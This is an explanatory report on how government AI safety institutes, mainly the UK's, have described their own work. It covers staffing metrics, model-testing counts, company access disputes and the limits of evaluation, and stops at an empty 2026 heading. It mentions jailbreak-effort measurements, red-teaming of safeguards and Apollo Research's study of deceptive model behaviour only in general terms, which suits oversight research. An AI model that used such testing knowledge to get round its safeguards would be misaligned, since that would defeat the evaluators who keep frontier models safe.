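# How government AI safety institutes have reported on their own work, and how far those reports hold up

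## What are government AI safety institutes, and how do they report on themselves?

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and studies the risks they may pose. It passes on what it learns to ministers, other governments and the companies that build the models. The UK founded the first one in November 2023. A year later, *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, counted ten equivalent bodies. Their work is publicly funded but mostly out of public view, so much of what outsiders know about them comes from the institutes' own accounts.

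### Why governments wanted their own tests

The immediate prompt was ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, called it "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document of the UK institute. (DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry to which the institute belongs.)

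DSIT also argued that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, and that most of this testing went on inside the companies that had built them. The companies' tests followed no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some questions also called for knowledge that states guard closely. For example, a tester has to know a good deal about chemical weapons to judge whether a model's advice on one would work. Finally, DSIT argued that officials had to understand the technology better before they could write sensible policy.

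The UK had already started in April 2023, when the government committed £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models, meaning large general-purpose AI systems. In June the government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that the chair would report directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, and that AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. It kept the same chair, and the taskforce's research team formed the core of the new staff.

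### What an institute does

DSIT gave the new body three jobs: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Unlike a safety inspection, it has no pass or fail result. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before the developer releases the model. An institute can also test a model that is already on the market, and may not need special permission to do so. A count of "models tested" can therefore mix work that depended on a company's cooperation with work that did not.

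The methods differ greatly in depth and in the resources they need. A fixed set of questions needs the fewest. In a policy paper on its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described giving 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models, whose accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In red-teaming, experts spend time trying to draw out a model's dangerous abilities or break its protections. Agent evaluations give a model longer tasks and tools such as a web browser, to see how far it gets by itself.

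An uplift study is a controlled trial that measures whether people, such as novices or computer science undergraduates, do a potentially harmful task better with AI than without it. The study's value comes from that comparison. In 2023 the AI Safety Institute and the security firm Trail of Bits examined whether language models helped novices carry out cyber-attacks, and concluded that they might, on a limited number of tasks. But this conclusion rested on experts' judgement of the models' output. The institute acknowledged that nobody had measured how well people did without the AI.

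Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A jailbreak is a way around them, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Testing safeguards is separate from testing capabilities, because a model may be able to explain how to do something dangerous but refuse to.

Besides testing, the UK institute funds outside researchers, briefs government departments and runs exercises with national security officials. Other governments and some AI developers use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, says on its website that it has over 100 technical staff.

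The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute's remit includes running unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, helping industry with voluntary standards, and assessing rival countries' models. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, put the institute's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget.

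Most institutes have no regulatory power. DSIT wrote in 2023 that the UK institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. The US institute works through voluntary agreements with developers. In 2024 the UK government set out plans to give its institute a basis in legislation, which Ilott and Leung called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. The institute's website still describes it as a directorate of DSIT, so officials in a minister's department write its reports.

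### Names and dates

The two best-known institutes have each changed their names, as has the network that links them to the others.

- April 2023: the UK government funds the Foundation Model Taskforce, which becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce later that year.
- November 2023: the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute.
- April 2024: the US AI Safety Institute, by now at work, signs a cooperation agreement with the UK institute.
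- November 2024: the International Network of AI Safety Institutes holds its first meeting, in San Francisco.
- 14 February 2025: the UK body becomes the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: the US body becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST, according to the Department of Commerce.
- December 2025: the network is by now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
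- May 2026: the UK institute announces a closer partnership with an Australian AI Safety Institute, on the AI Security Institute blog.
- October 2026: the US body is by now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada have institutes too.

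### From staff numbers to real effects

A hypothetical institute hires ten testers, who test three models over a year. They find a flaw in one that lets users get instructions for making a toxin. They tell the developer, which fixes the flaw before release.

The ten testers are an input, something the institute spends or hires. The three tests and the discovery are outputs, the things it produces. The repair is an outcome, because people outside the institute did something differently as a result. Judging whether the institute made the world safer also requires knowing its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If the developer's own staff would have found the flaw a week later, still before release, the institute saved them a week. If they would have missed it, the model would have been released with the flaw. The inputs,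 outputs and outcome are the same in both cases, but the impact is almost nothing in the first and large in the second. The institute cannot tell from its own files which case it is in.

Evaluators of public programmes have dealt with this problem for decades. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), which NIST published, applies their methods to technical standards for AI, and the same reasoning applies to institutes. A programme's impact is A − C, where A is the situation a year after the programme starts and C is the situation that a similar group without the programme has reached by then. Subtracting B, the situation before the programme starts, would also credit the programme with changes that had other causes.

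Suppose the imaginary institute also measures how long an expert needs to jailbreak a developer's models, and the time rises from one hour to ten in a year. If we only compare before and after, we would credit the institute with the full nine-hour increase. But if the time also rose by seven hours, from one to eight, at developers that never dealt with the institute, its real contribution was two hours.

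Finding C is the hard part because there are few frontier developers, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all worked with the UK institute, so hardly any comparable developers remain. Lane recommends starting to collect data before a programme begins and having experienced, independent evaluators assess it. The institutes are already familiar with this approach, since an uplift study makes the same kind of comparison with an AI model in place of the programme.

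### The documents

An institute accounts for itself in several kinds of document, and most of them stay at the input and output end of this chain.

The earliest UK reports of this kind were the chair's four progress reports, published in 2023 and 2024. Hogarth answered to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, and he presumably wrote partly for them and partly for the researchers he hoped to recruit. A body that is a few months old has little to report besides appointments and partnerships. The institute's own policy paper of February 2024 also describes inputs, such as its two dozen researchers, their "over 165 years of combined experience" and its 22 partner organisations. Such documents tend to leave out what the tests found, often because there is little to report yet.

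An anniversary review, written by senior staff, covers a longer period. Oliver Ilott, then the UK institute's director, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, wrote theirs in November 2024 for a general audience and ended it by inviting job applications. They reported that the institute had evaluated 16 models, but they did not list the models, distinguish tests done before release from those done after, or describe any changes developers had made in response. They wrote frankly about the limits of the tests, which they called "a new science".

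The year-end list is the most promotional kind of report. Adam Beaumont, who had become director only a few months earlier, set out ten achievements for staff, partners and the wider public in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Most are outputs, such as more than 30 models tested to date, a paper in *Science* with over 76,000 participants, and new software tools. At least one, on the institute's own mission, culture and leadership, is closer to an input. The nearest thing to an outcome is the claim that the institute found serious vulnerabilities in AI systems and helped to fix them, but Beaumont does not describe the fixes or consider whether the developers would have made them anyway. He lists no failures or missed goals.

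Unlike the other kinds of document, a technical trends report is about AI, and the institute appears in it mainly as the source of the data. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 names dozens of contributors and, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025), is intended for governments, industry and the public. It contains far more evidence than the other kinds, and is easy to misread as evidence about the institute. For example, the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that an expert needed about 40 times as much effort to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. This is good evidence that the later model had better protection. But the before-and-after comparison doesn't show what would have happened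 without the institute, and developers have their own reasons to improve their safeguards.

The last type of report is the parent department's annual report and accounts, which officials write for Parliament. DSIT's *Accountability report* calls Parliament their "primary user". These accounts follow formal rules that don't apply to blog posts, but the institute is a very small part of the department. In its accounts for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) reported total spending of £15.5 billion and gave the institute a few sentences, chiefly about the trends report, the number of models tested and the number of staff. The table of main areas of spend has no line for the institute. The department lists the institute under an outcome called "technology you can trust", whose only key indicator is the share of UK adults who report coming across potentially harmful content or behaviour online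 in a four-week period (66% in mid-2025). The institute's work seems unlikely to affect that figure.

### What secrecy keeps out

Some of these gaps have good reasons. Detailed results from a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon might themselves help someone make one, and Ilott and Leung said the institute could not release all its results because of sensitive material. The AI Safety Institute also kept the details of its methodology confidential to prevent manipulation, since a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to do well on them.

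Commercial interests also limit disclosure. An institute that tests a model before release learns things about it that the developer regards as trade secrets. The UK institute said in 2024 that it would publish only "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary information and anything that touched national security. Voluntary access probably also discourages institutes from publishing things a company would dislike, since the company can decline to cooperate next time, though the institutes do not describe this as a constraint on what they write.

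For its first two years, the UK institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Even the trends report contains only selected, aggregated results, and it does not name the two models in its jailbreak comparison. Readers therefore cannot ask the developer what it changed between them, or whether the institute's testers contributed to the change.

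## What did the UK institute claim in its first year, and how did it measure progress?

When Ian Hogarth became chair of the UK taskforce in June 2023, its parent department employed one researcher who specialised in frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar. He had three years' experience in the field and had paused his PhD to join the government that April. Hogarth referred to this starting point in three of the four progress reports he published between September 2023 and May 2024. For most of that period, the progress he reported was in hiring, which he measured in an unusual way, by the research team's combined years of experience with frontier AI. Ilott and Leung's anniversary review in November 2024 no longer gave that figure or the numbers of researchers and partner organisations.

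| Date | Years of frontier AI experience | Technical researchers | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 (starting point) | 3 | 1 | no figure |
| 7 September 2023 | over 50 | no figure | 4 |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 | no figure | 11 |
| 5 February 2024 | 168 | 23 | over 20 |
| 20 May 2024 | no figure | over 30 | no figure |
| November 2024 | no figure | no figure | no figure |

### September and October 2023

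The Frontier AI Taskforce was 11 weeks old when Hogarth published its first progress report (2023), in which he mostly announced appointments. He named seven members of an advisory board, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and three serving national security officials. Yarin Gal, who headed a machine-learning group at Oxford, would become research director while keeping his university post. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, would help plan the research before the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. Ilott had come from the Prime Minister's office to run the organisation.

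Hogarth also announced partnerships with the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits and three non-profits: the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities. The Taskforce was only "engaging" with two other research organisations, Redwood Research and RAND. Hogarth planned to enlarge the team by "another order of magnitude", or about tenfold, but set no date.

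Seven weeks later, two days before the summit, Hogarth (2023) reported in *Frontier AI Taskforce* that the research team had tripled its capacity and the network had grown to 11 partners. These now included Redwood and RAND, which partly fulfilled what he had hinted at in September. The taskforce had also recruited Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of advanced AI, and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on evaluating AI's social harms. Hogarth promised 10-minute demonstrations of AI risks on the first day of the summit, and in his third report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) said they had gone ahead.

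Other claims were premature. In September Hogarth had written that the leading companies had committed to giving "deep model access", but in October the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) was still working with them to secure it. He also reported that the Taskforce had helped to establish Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, and wrote that such advances "fundamentally change the kind of projects researchers can take on". The computer had not yet been built, and DSIT dates its launch to July 2025, about 20 months later.

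The Taskforce also claimed in its October report that its research team "and partners" had published hundreds of papers at top conferences. It was only 18 weeks old and can't have produced that many, so the number mostly reflects work these researchers and organisations did before they were involved with the Taskforce.

### Arrivals and departures

By the third report, in February 2024, the Taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth announced that it had begun testing models before their release and had two new research directors: Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford.

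However, an announced recruit may not have started work yet. In *Why I joined AISI* (AISI is the institute's abbreviation), Irving says he started in April, two months after the announcement.

Hogarth announced two departures in the middle of a paragraph about the team's growing strength. He began by saying that the institute had used the months since the summit to "consolidate and strengthen" its staff, and ended with the latest increase in the team's years of experience. In between, he thanked Krueger, who was returning to academia and advocacy, for six months' help. He also wrote that the institute and Chowdhury had agreed to find other ways of collaborating, "in part" so that she could concentrate on her other projects, but he didn't give the rest of the reason.

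Krueger was originally announced for a role in the run-up to the summit, and his departure is consistent with that. BusinessCloud, a business news site, called the role "consultative" at the time. But Hogarth had listed him under the recruitment of expert researchers, and a reader could easily have taken him for a permanent member of staff.

Hogarth described Chowdhury's role inconsistently. In October he listed her as a recruit who "joins us from Humane Intelligence", but later in the same report he described her as that organisation's current chief executive. In February, when he reported that she was leaving, he wrote that the institute had announced her as a research director in October, but his October report had not given her that title. He may have had a different announcement in mind. She left within about three months of the October report. The technology industry's trade body, techUK,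 was blunter than Hogarth, calling her exit a "notable loss" in its *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024). Of the four senior researchers Hogarth had introduced in his first two reports, only Gal and Leung remained.

DSIT had made its own promises in the institute's founding document of November 2023. It said it would "shortly" begin the process of appointing a chief executive, and it promised the institute priority access to public computing power. It also promised funding at the 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, if the institute could show that it still needed the money. None of the next three documents mentions a chief executive, and Ilott signed the anniversary review as director.

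DSIT had also expected a wide range of tests, including tests for disinformation, biased outputs and harms to privacy. The programme Hogarth described in February was narrower. Its work on misuse concentrated on chemical and biological capabilities and cyber-attacks, and its work on society would look mainly at how AI affects the people who interact with it and what they use it for. The institute had 23 researchers, so it probably had to narrow its work somewhere.

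### Counting years of experience

Hogarth first proposed his measure tentatively. In September 2023 he wrote that "if this is our metric for state capacity", the Taskforce had increased it by an order of magnitude in 11 weeks. In October he recalled this as a commitment to hold the Taskforce accountable by tracking the number. By February 2024 the measure had become "our core KPI" (key performance indicator).

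There was a reasonable case for measuring progress by the team's total experience. Hogarth said the Taskforce's hardest challenge had been persuading leading AI researchers to join the government, because companies paid far more. A government body can't test anything without experts, and may test badly if it has only beginners. Total experience rises with a team's size and seniority, and a single number is easy to follow.

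The drawback is that a single number doesn't show which of the two has changed. One recruit with eight years' experience adds as much as eight recruits with one year each, but the eight could run more tests at the same time, while the one might be better at designing a test that nobody has tried. Taken literally, the measure also adds nothing for a virologist or professional hacker who is new to AI, although the need for such knowledge was one of the reasons for having a government institute. It also leaves out the civil servants, even though Hogarth wrote that building their team had been as important as building the technical one.

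Hogarth did not publish how he counted years of experience, and the method could affect the total. He credited Irving with eight years in machine learning, but eight months later Irving wrote that he had worked on AI and machine learning for ten. They may have been describing slightly different things, but a two-year discrepancy for one person is large when the whole team's reported gain over three months was 18 years. It is also unclear whether someone like Gal, who kept his job at Oxford, counted in full, or whether the total included people who had accepted a job but not yet started.

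The team's combined experience then grew much more slowly. It rose by about 100 years in the seven weeks to the end of October 2023, or roughly 14 years a week. From November to January it rose from 150 to 168 years, an increase of 12%, or less than 1.5 years a week. Some of that increase may have come from existing staff gaining experience, since 23 researchers who each work at the institute for three months add 5.75 years, almost a third of the 18. But the total also subtracts the experience of people who left, so departures may have offset several good hires. If the tenfold growth that Hogarth planned in September referred to this measure, the goal was about 500 years, and the institute had reached a third of it.

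That was the last published value. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) gives no figure and does not explain why Hogarth left it out, and Ilott and Leung did not bring it back. Perhaps the institute had tests and software to show by then, and no longer needed to advertise its staff's experience. Perhaps the number had stopped growing impressively. Dropping it was defensible, since it was a measure for a start-up's first months. But Hogarth had called it the institute's core measure of performance only three and a half months earlier, and he did not replace it.

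### The headcount target

In February 2024 Hogarth reported that the institute had 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. In an earlier written answer to Parliament, republished on the website Parallel Parliament, a minister said the Frontier AI Taskforce had 14 researchers. The answer is undated, but the body had that name only from 7 September 2023 until early November.

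The core KPI could hide growth in the number of researchers. If the 14 were the team at the end of October, they averaged almost 11 years' experience (150 ÷ 14). By February the average was about seven (168 ÷ 23). The number of researchers would have risen by 64% but their combined experience by only 12%, which would mean the institute was hiring more junior people, losing senior ones, or both. Hiring junior staff to run tests that senior staff have designed is a sensible way to expand, but the core KPI would have shown little growth. If the 14 date from September, the average would have been under four years at that point and would have risen by February, not fallen.

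Researchers were also a small part of the operation. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the minister Saqib Bhatti said the institute and the department's AI policy directorate together had roughly 200 officials in February 2024, but he did not give the institute's share.

By 20 May the institute had over 30 technical researchers, about seven more than three and a half months earlier, which meant it had added about two a month. To reach 50 by the end of December it needed to add almost three a month, and to reach 60 about four. Hogarth did not mention the target in May, and Ilott and Leung gave no headcount in November, weeks before the deadline.

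The institute does not seem to have published a staffing figure for the end of 2024, so outsiders can't tell for certain whether it met the target. The summary of the institute's year in DSIT's *Performance report* (2025) covers its new name and a new team on criminal misuse, but not its size. The next official number is in DSIT's accounts for the year to March 2026, which report that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff.

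If the institute's technical team grew steadily from 30 in May 2024 to 100 in March 2026, it added about three people a month and had about 53 at the end of 2024, which is inside the target range. If it kept to its slower pace of early 2024, it had about 45. "Technical staff" may also be a broader category than "technical researchers", which would make the estimate of 53 too high. The institute probably finished 2024 near its target, either above or below it.

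### From partnerships to products

From the beginning, Hogarth called the Taskforce a start-up inside government and compared his reports to the updates that start-ups send to investors. He extended the comparison in May 2024, writing that the institute had spent a year building "state capacity" "and now we ship".

AISI had run safety tests and published headline results for models already on the market, released its evaluation software, Inspect, and supplied the secretariat for the interim international scientific report on AI safety. The previous September, Hogarth had mostly had names and plans to report, but outsiders could now read some results and run the software themselves.

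The same report still made many claims of the older kind. Hogarth's list of what the institute had built in its first year included plans for a San Francisco office and a new website. He also wrote that the institute's own AI agents had put it among the top three teams on GAIA, a popular test of AI assistants. The achievement is modest beside the others, but this is one of the few claims in the five documents that compares the institute with anyone else on a common scale.

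The partner count, which had gone from four to 11 to more than 20, disappeared at this point. It had never been very informative, because "partner" covered such different relationships. Trail of Bits, for example, worked with the institute on its study of novices and cyber-attacks. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project were to join the Taskforce on secondment and develop tests of AI's social effects, but Hogarth did not mention the secondments again. Each organisation counted as one partner, as did Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, and OpenMined, which builds software for sharing access to data and models.

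The institute's research came more slowly than its testing. In February Hogarth wrote that readers would hear more about foundational safety research "in the coming months", but in May he had almost nothing to add. According to Irving, most of the technical work was still evaluations when he started in April, which helps to explain the delay.

The May report also promised a programme to help society withstand the risks of AI, which the technology secretary was to launch at a summit in Seoul that week. This seems to be the "systemic AI safety" grants scheme. Applications for grants of up to £200,000 opened about five months later, on 15 October, according to the AI Security Institute's list of its posts.

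### The anniversary review

Ilott and Leung grouped the first year's work under three headings: becoming an authority on testing, encouraging research on AI safety, and working with governments and companies on global standards. These are close to the three functions DSIT had set out a year before, with some shifts. DSIT had expected the institute to carry out foundational research as well as bring other researchers together, while the review emphasizes getting others to do "orders of magnitude more research". The institute was doing some research of its own by then, with Irving spending most of his time on safety cases, or arguments for why a given AI system is safe. DSIT had also suggested a process for academics and the public to report harms from AI, which the review does not mention.

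The evidence Ilott and Leung cited in the review included two programmes that were too new to have produced any research. The grants had opened only a month earlier, and the institute had launched its bounty for new evaluations on 5 November.

Ilott and Leung three times described the institute or its work as world leading, without comparing it with anything. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gave this some outside support, calling the institute the most advanced government programme for evaluating AI risks. But the institute was the first of its kind in the world and only a year old, so all its rivals were at least as new.

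The review is more careful about what the tests can establish. Ilott and Leung wrote that the tests are not "government safety certificates", a position DSIT had already taken in 2023.

The caution has a scientific basis. Testers can show that a model is able to plan a cyber-attack by getting it to do so, but if they fail, others with more time or better tools might still succeed. Irving told TIME that the science was not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks", and that some of the experiments needed for greater confidence were possible only inside the companies. The review's count of 16 models therefore measures how much testing took place and can't be used to judge how many of the models were safe.

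Ilott and Leung acknowledged that some results would stay unpublished. TIME reported that the institute also often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings, and that it gave security and intellectual property as its reasons.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

In February 2024, Hogarth used the word "outcomes" for two results of the institute's work around the Bletchley summit. The first was that nine AI companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models, which is an outcome in the usual sense, or at least the promise of one. The second was that ministers had decided to turn the Taskforce into a longer-term institute with a larger mission. That decision was good for the institute, but it is an input to the institute's work.

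He followed this with praise from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. All four worked for companies whose models the institute might want to test. They were also welcoming a new body that had done little so far, so their comments are evidence of goodwill, not results.

The table sorts the main claims from the five documents more strictly.

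| Claim | Date of report | Kind | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 years of frontier AI experience | February 2024 | Input | Unpublished method; no later figure |
| Over 20 partner organisations | February 2024 | Input | Very different relationships count equally |
| Over 30 technical researchers | May 2024 | Input | Target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year |
| Help in establishing Isambard-AI | October 2023 | Input | Launch came in July 2025 |
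| Release of Inspect | May 2024 | Output | Free for anyone to use and inspect |
| Interim scientific report | May 2024 | Output | Institute supplied the secretariat, and outside experts wrote the report |
| Evaluations of 16 models | November 2024 | Output | No list of models or full results |
| Nine companies agree to testing by governments | February 2024 | Outcome | A voluntary promise, made at a summit |
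| 16 companies commit to identify, assess and manage AI risks | November 2024 | Outcome | A promise, made at a summit |
| Other governments and some leading developers use Inspect | November 2024 | Outcome | No names or numbers of users |

The institute's contribution is hardest to isolate in the two rows about company promises, because prime ministers, technology secretaries and diplomats also worked on those agreements, and the companies may have wanted to sign something anyway. Its contribution is clearer with Inspect, because the institute wrote the software and other organisations chose to use it, though some might otherwise have used a different tool or built their own. None of the five documents contains an example of a developer changing a model because of something the institute found.

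## Did AI companies give the UK institute the access it announced?

Testers need to see a model before release if the developer is to fix flaws before the public can use it. The UK institute has no power to demand this access. Its early reports implied that the leading companies had agreed to provide it at the Bletchley summit, but the actual agreement was vaguer, and in early 2024 most of the companies were reportedly not sharing their unreleased models. Access then became much more regular until September 2026, when news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers.

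### What the companies promised in 2023

Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced the first promise of access in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) on 12 June. He said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models" for research and safety purposes, as quoted by BusinessCloud. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

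A company could keep its promise of "early or priority" access in two ways. Early access presumably means access before release, but priority access could mean much less, such as a higher query limit for officials on a model that paying customers can already use. In October 2023 the Taskforce was still negotiating over "deep model access", so the June promise had evidently not settled the details.

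The Bletchley promise of 2 November 2023 involved more companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out the promise and lists ten countries, the European Union and ten company names. It lists Google and Google DeepMind separately, which probably explains why Hogarth later counted nine companies. The document is a chair's statement, which is the chair's own summary of what a meeting concluded, and participants do not normally sign one. The companies do not appear to have signed any other text on testing at the summit.

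On the same day, the UK government issued a press release in much stronger terms, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. In it, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both welcomed the new institute, but neither promised to give it a model. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, was the most sceptical contributor, saying that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

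Over the next six months, Hogarth, the institute's chair, described the same outcome twice more, in the *Third progress report* (2024) and in the fourth, which AISI published in May 2024.

| Date | Source | What the companies had done at Bletchley |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2023 | Chair's statement | "recognised the importance" of collaborating with governments |
| 2 November 2023 | Press release | "agree a plan for safety testing of frontier AI models" |
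| 2 November 2023 | Sunak, in the press release | reached a "historic agreement" on testing before and after release |
| 5 February 2024 | Hogarth | "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released" |
| 20 May 2024 | AISI | "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations" |

A company can recognise the importance of collaborating without saying which models it will hand over, to which government, or how long before release. Even the press release is cautiously worded in its details. It gives governments a role "in seeing that external safety testing of frontier AI models occurs", which a government could fill by checking that somebody else had done the tests. Hogarth's sentence of February 2024 is not cautious in this way, and elsewhere in the same report he referred to "the commitment to pre-deployment testing". By May his wording was again close to the chair's statement,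 though he still called the outcome a "testing agreement".

### Was there a commitment to break?

The disagreement became public in February 2024. According to China Daily, the Financial Times reported that the companies had agreed in November to submit their software to the institute's tests and possibly make changes if it found faults. People close to the companies pointed out that they had no legal obligation to change or delay a release because of a test, and urged the institute to work faster. Hogarth replied on LinkedIn by repeating his statement from the progress report that companies had agreed governments should test their models before release. A government spokesperson said testing was already under way.

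These statements are compatible, because the companies' side was talking about what happens after a test and Hogarth about whether a test takes place. But neither he nor the spokesperson pointed to a document in which a company had promised to hand over its next model.

Critics later accused OpenAI, Anthropic and others of breaking a promise to the institute. The case against the companies is that a Prime Minister had publicly announced an agreement, many people working on AI policy believed in it, and no company seems to have corrected them. Amodei and Hassabis had also lent their names to the press release that announced the plan. If a company lets a government believe it has made a promise and benefits from the goodwill, it has little reason to complain when people hold it to that promise.

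Sunak was hosting the summit, so he had an incentive to describe its results generously. Companies had reason not to contradict him publicly, because they were about to start working with his new institute. The companies and the government may also still have been negotiating what access would mean in practice, which would make it hard for a company to say exactly what it had agreed to.

The companies seem to have agreed in principle that governments should test models, some of them before release, without committing to submit any particular model. If so, a company could withhold one model without breaking a promise, though it would have been hard to describe as collaborating if it had withheld every model.

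### Politico's account and the institute's reply

In April 2024, nearly six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not let the institute test their models before release. OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models, and four people close to the matter said neither company had given the institute access. Anthropic had released its latest models in March and had not yet let the institute test a model before release. Politico identified only Google DeepMind as having allowed testing before release.

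The companies gave different explanations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company was working with the institute on how testing before release might be done, but he called it "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Developers often adjust a model until shortly before release, so outside testers may spend their time on a version that the public never uses. If the developer waits to give access until the model is final, the testers may have only a few days.

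Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and a former UK deputy prime minister, objected to the idea itself, saying that companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. His objection has some force, since ten institutes asking for two weeks each could delay a release for months. But testing before release mattered most for Meta, because it let anyone download its models, and a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

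Parts of Hogarth's fourth progress report, published a month later, read like a reply to Politico, though he did not mention it. He wrote that the institute had seen "real engagement from the leading companies" on testing before release and would share more later. He also suggested that a network of institutes would make it simpler for companies to deal with many countries at once, which was roughly the difficulty Clegg had complained about.

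The firm evidence in AISI's report was limited to one frontier model, which Hogarth said the institute had tested before deployment. The Chancellor had already announced this test in the Budget, and Hogarth named neither the model nor its developer. In February he had written that testing had started on "models from leading AI companies". One completed test is consistent with Politico's account, especially if the model came from Google DeepMind.

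What happened with Anthropic is less clear. In February, techUK had named both Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies whose systems the institute was testing before release. Hogarth's report did not name any company as having its systems tested, so techUK may have had other information or inferred the names from the list of Bletchley participants. Anthropic may also have allowed some early work that Politico's sources did not consider a proper test. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, which makes it hard for either side to correct a wrong report.

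### From one test to several

Access improved later in 2024. The UK institute and its US counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The UK institute reported "several pre-deployment tests" in a post written before it was renamed the AI Security Institute.

The government also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. Google DeepMind and the institute announced a new one in December, which included shared access to the company's models for joint research. Such a memorandum sets out what the parties intend to do and usually has no legal force. It is better evidence of an understanding than a chair's summary of a meeting, because the company has signed it, but the company can still withhold a model.

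### What the model counts leave out

The institute reported testing 16 models by November 2024 and more than 30 by December 2025, but neither count separates tests done before release from those done after.

The post that mentioned "several" early tests also said that the institute had published results for four models from major companies, and according to the fourth progress report those models were already publicly available. If the four are among the 16, the institute could have tested at least a quarter of the 16 without special access from a developer. If "several" also means three to six, that leaves another six to nine models, which the institute could have tested at any time.

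The second figure is cumulative, so the institute tested at least 15 more models in the 13 months between the two reviews. That is about the same pace as in its first year, although it had many more technical staff by the end. It may have tested each model more thoroughly or moved staff into research, but the count would be the same in either case.

The total also doesn't show how much access testers had, because it counts an afternoon with a public chatbot the same as a month with an unrestricted version. An ordinary customer account is enough for testing a model's safeguards, but measuring dangerous abilities directly requires a version that does not refuse, which normally only the developer can supply. Testers may also want to see the model's reasoning or talk to the engineers who trained it.

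A cumulative count of models tested also cannot go down. Suppose the institute asks for ten new models in a year, receives six before release, and buys access to the other four once they are on the market. It can truthfully report ten more models tested. If developers give it only two before release the next year and it buys access to eight, it can again report ten more, though its early access has fallen by two-thirds. Readers would need a list of refusals, or at least the number of them, to notice the change.

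### Gemini 2.5 Pro

A 2025 dispute over a Google model showed how much the missing dates matter. On 25 March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental. It did not include a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and the tests done on it. Fortune reported in April that this appeared to break promises Google had made to governments. Google published a short model card about three weeks after the release and more detail later.

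In August, TIME reported that 60 UK parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other companies made around the Seoul summit in May 2024. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, which objected mainly to the delay in publishing safety information.

The Seoul commitments are more specific than the Bletchley statement, but they don't guarantee access either. Under them, companies should be open about how, "if at all", outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing a model's risks. A company could keep this commitment without showing the institute anything, as long as it said so. The parliamentarians had a stronger case on late publication than they would have had on access.

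Google answered that it was honouring its commitments and that the UK institute was among the outside bodies that had tested Gemini 2.5. The claim about testing would be true even if the institute's test took place on 26 March. The institute could have settled the question by giving the date of its test. Its usual reasons for secrecy seem weak here, since the model was already public and the date would not help anyone misuse it.

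### The interruption of 2026

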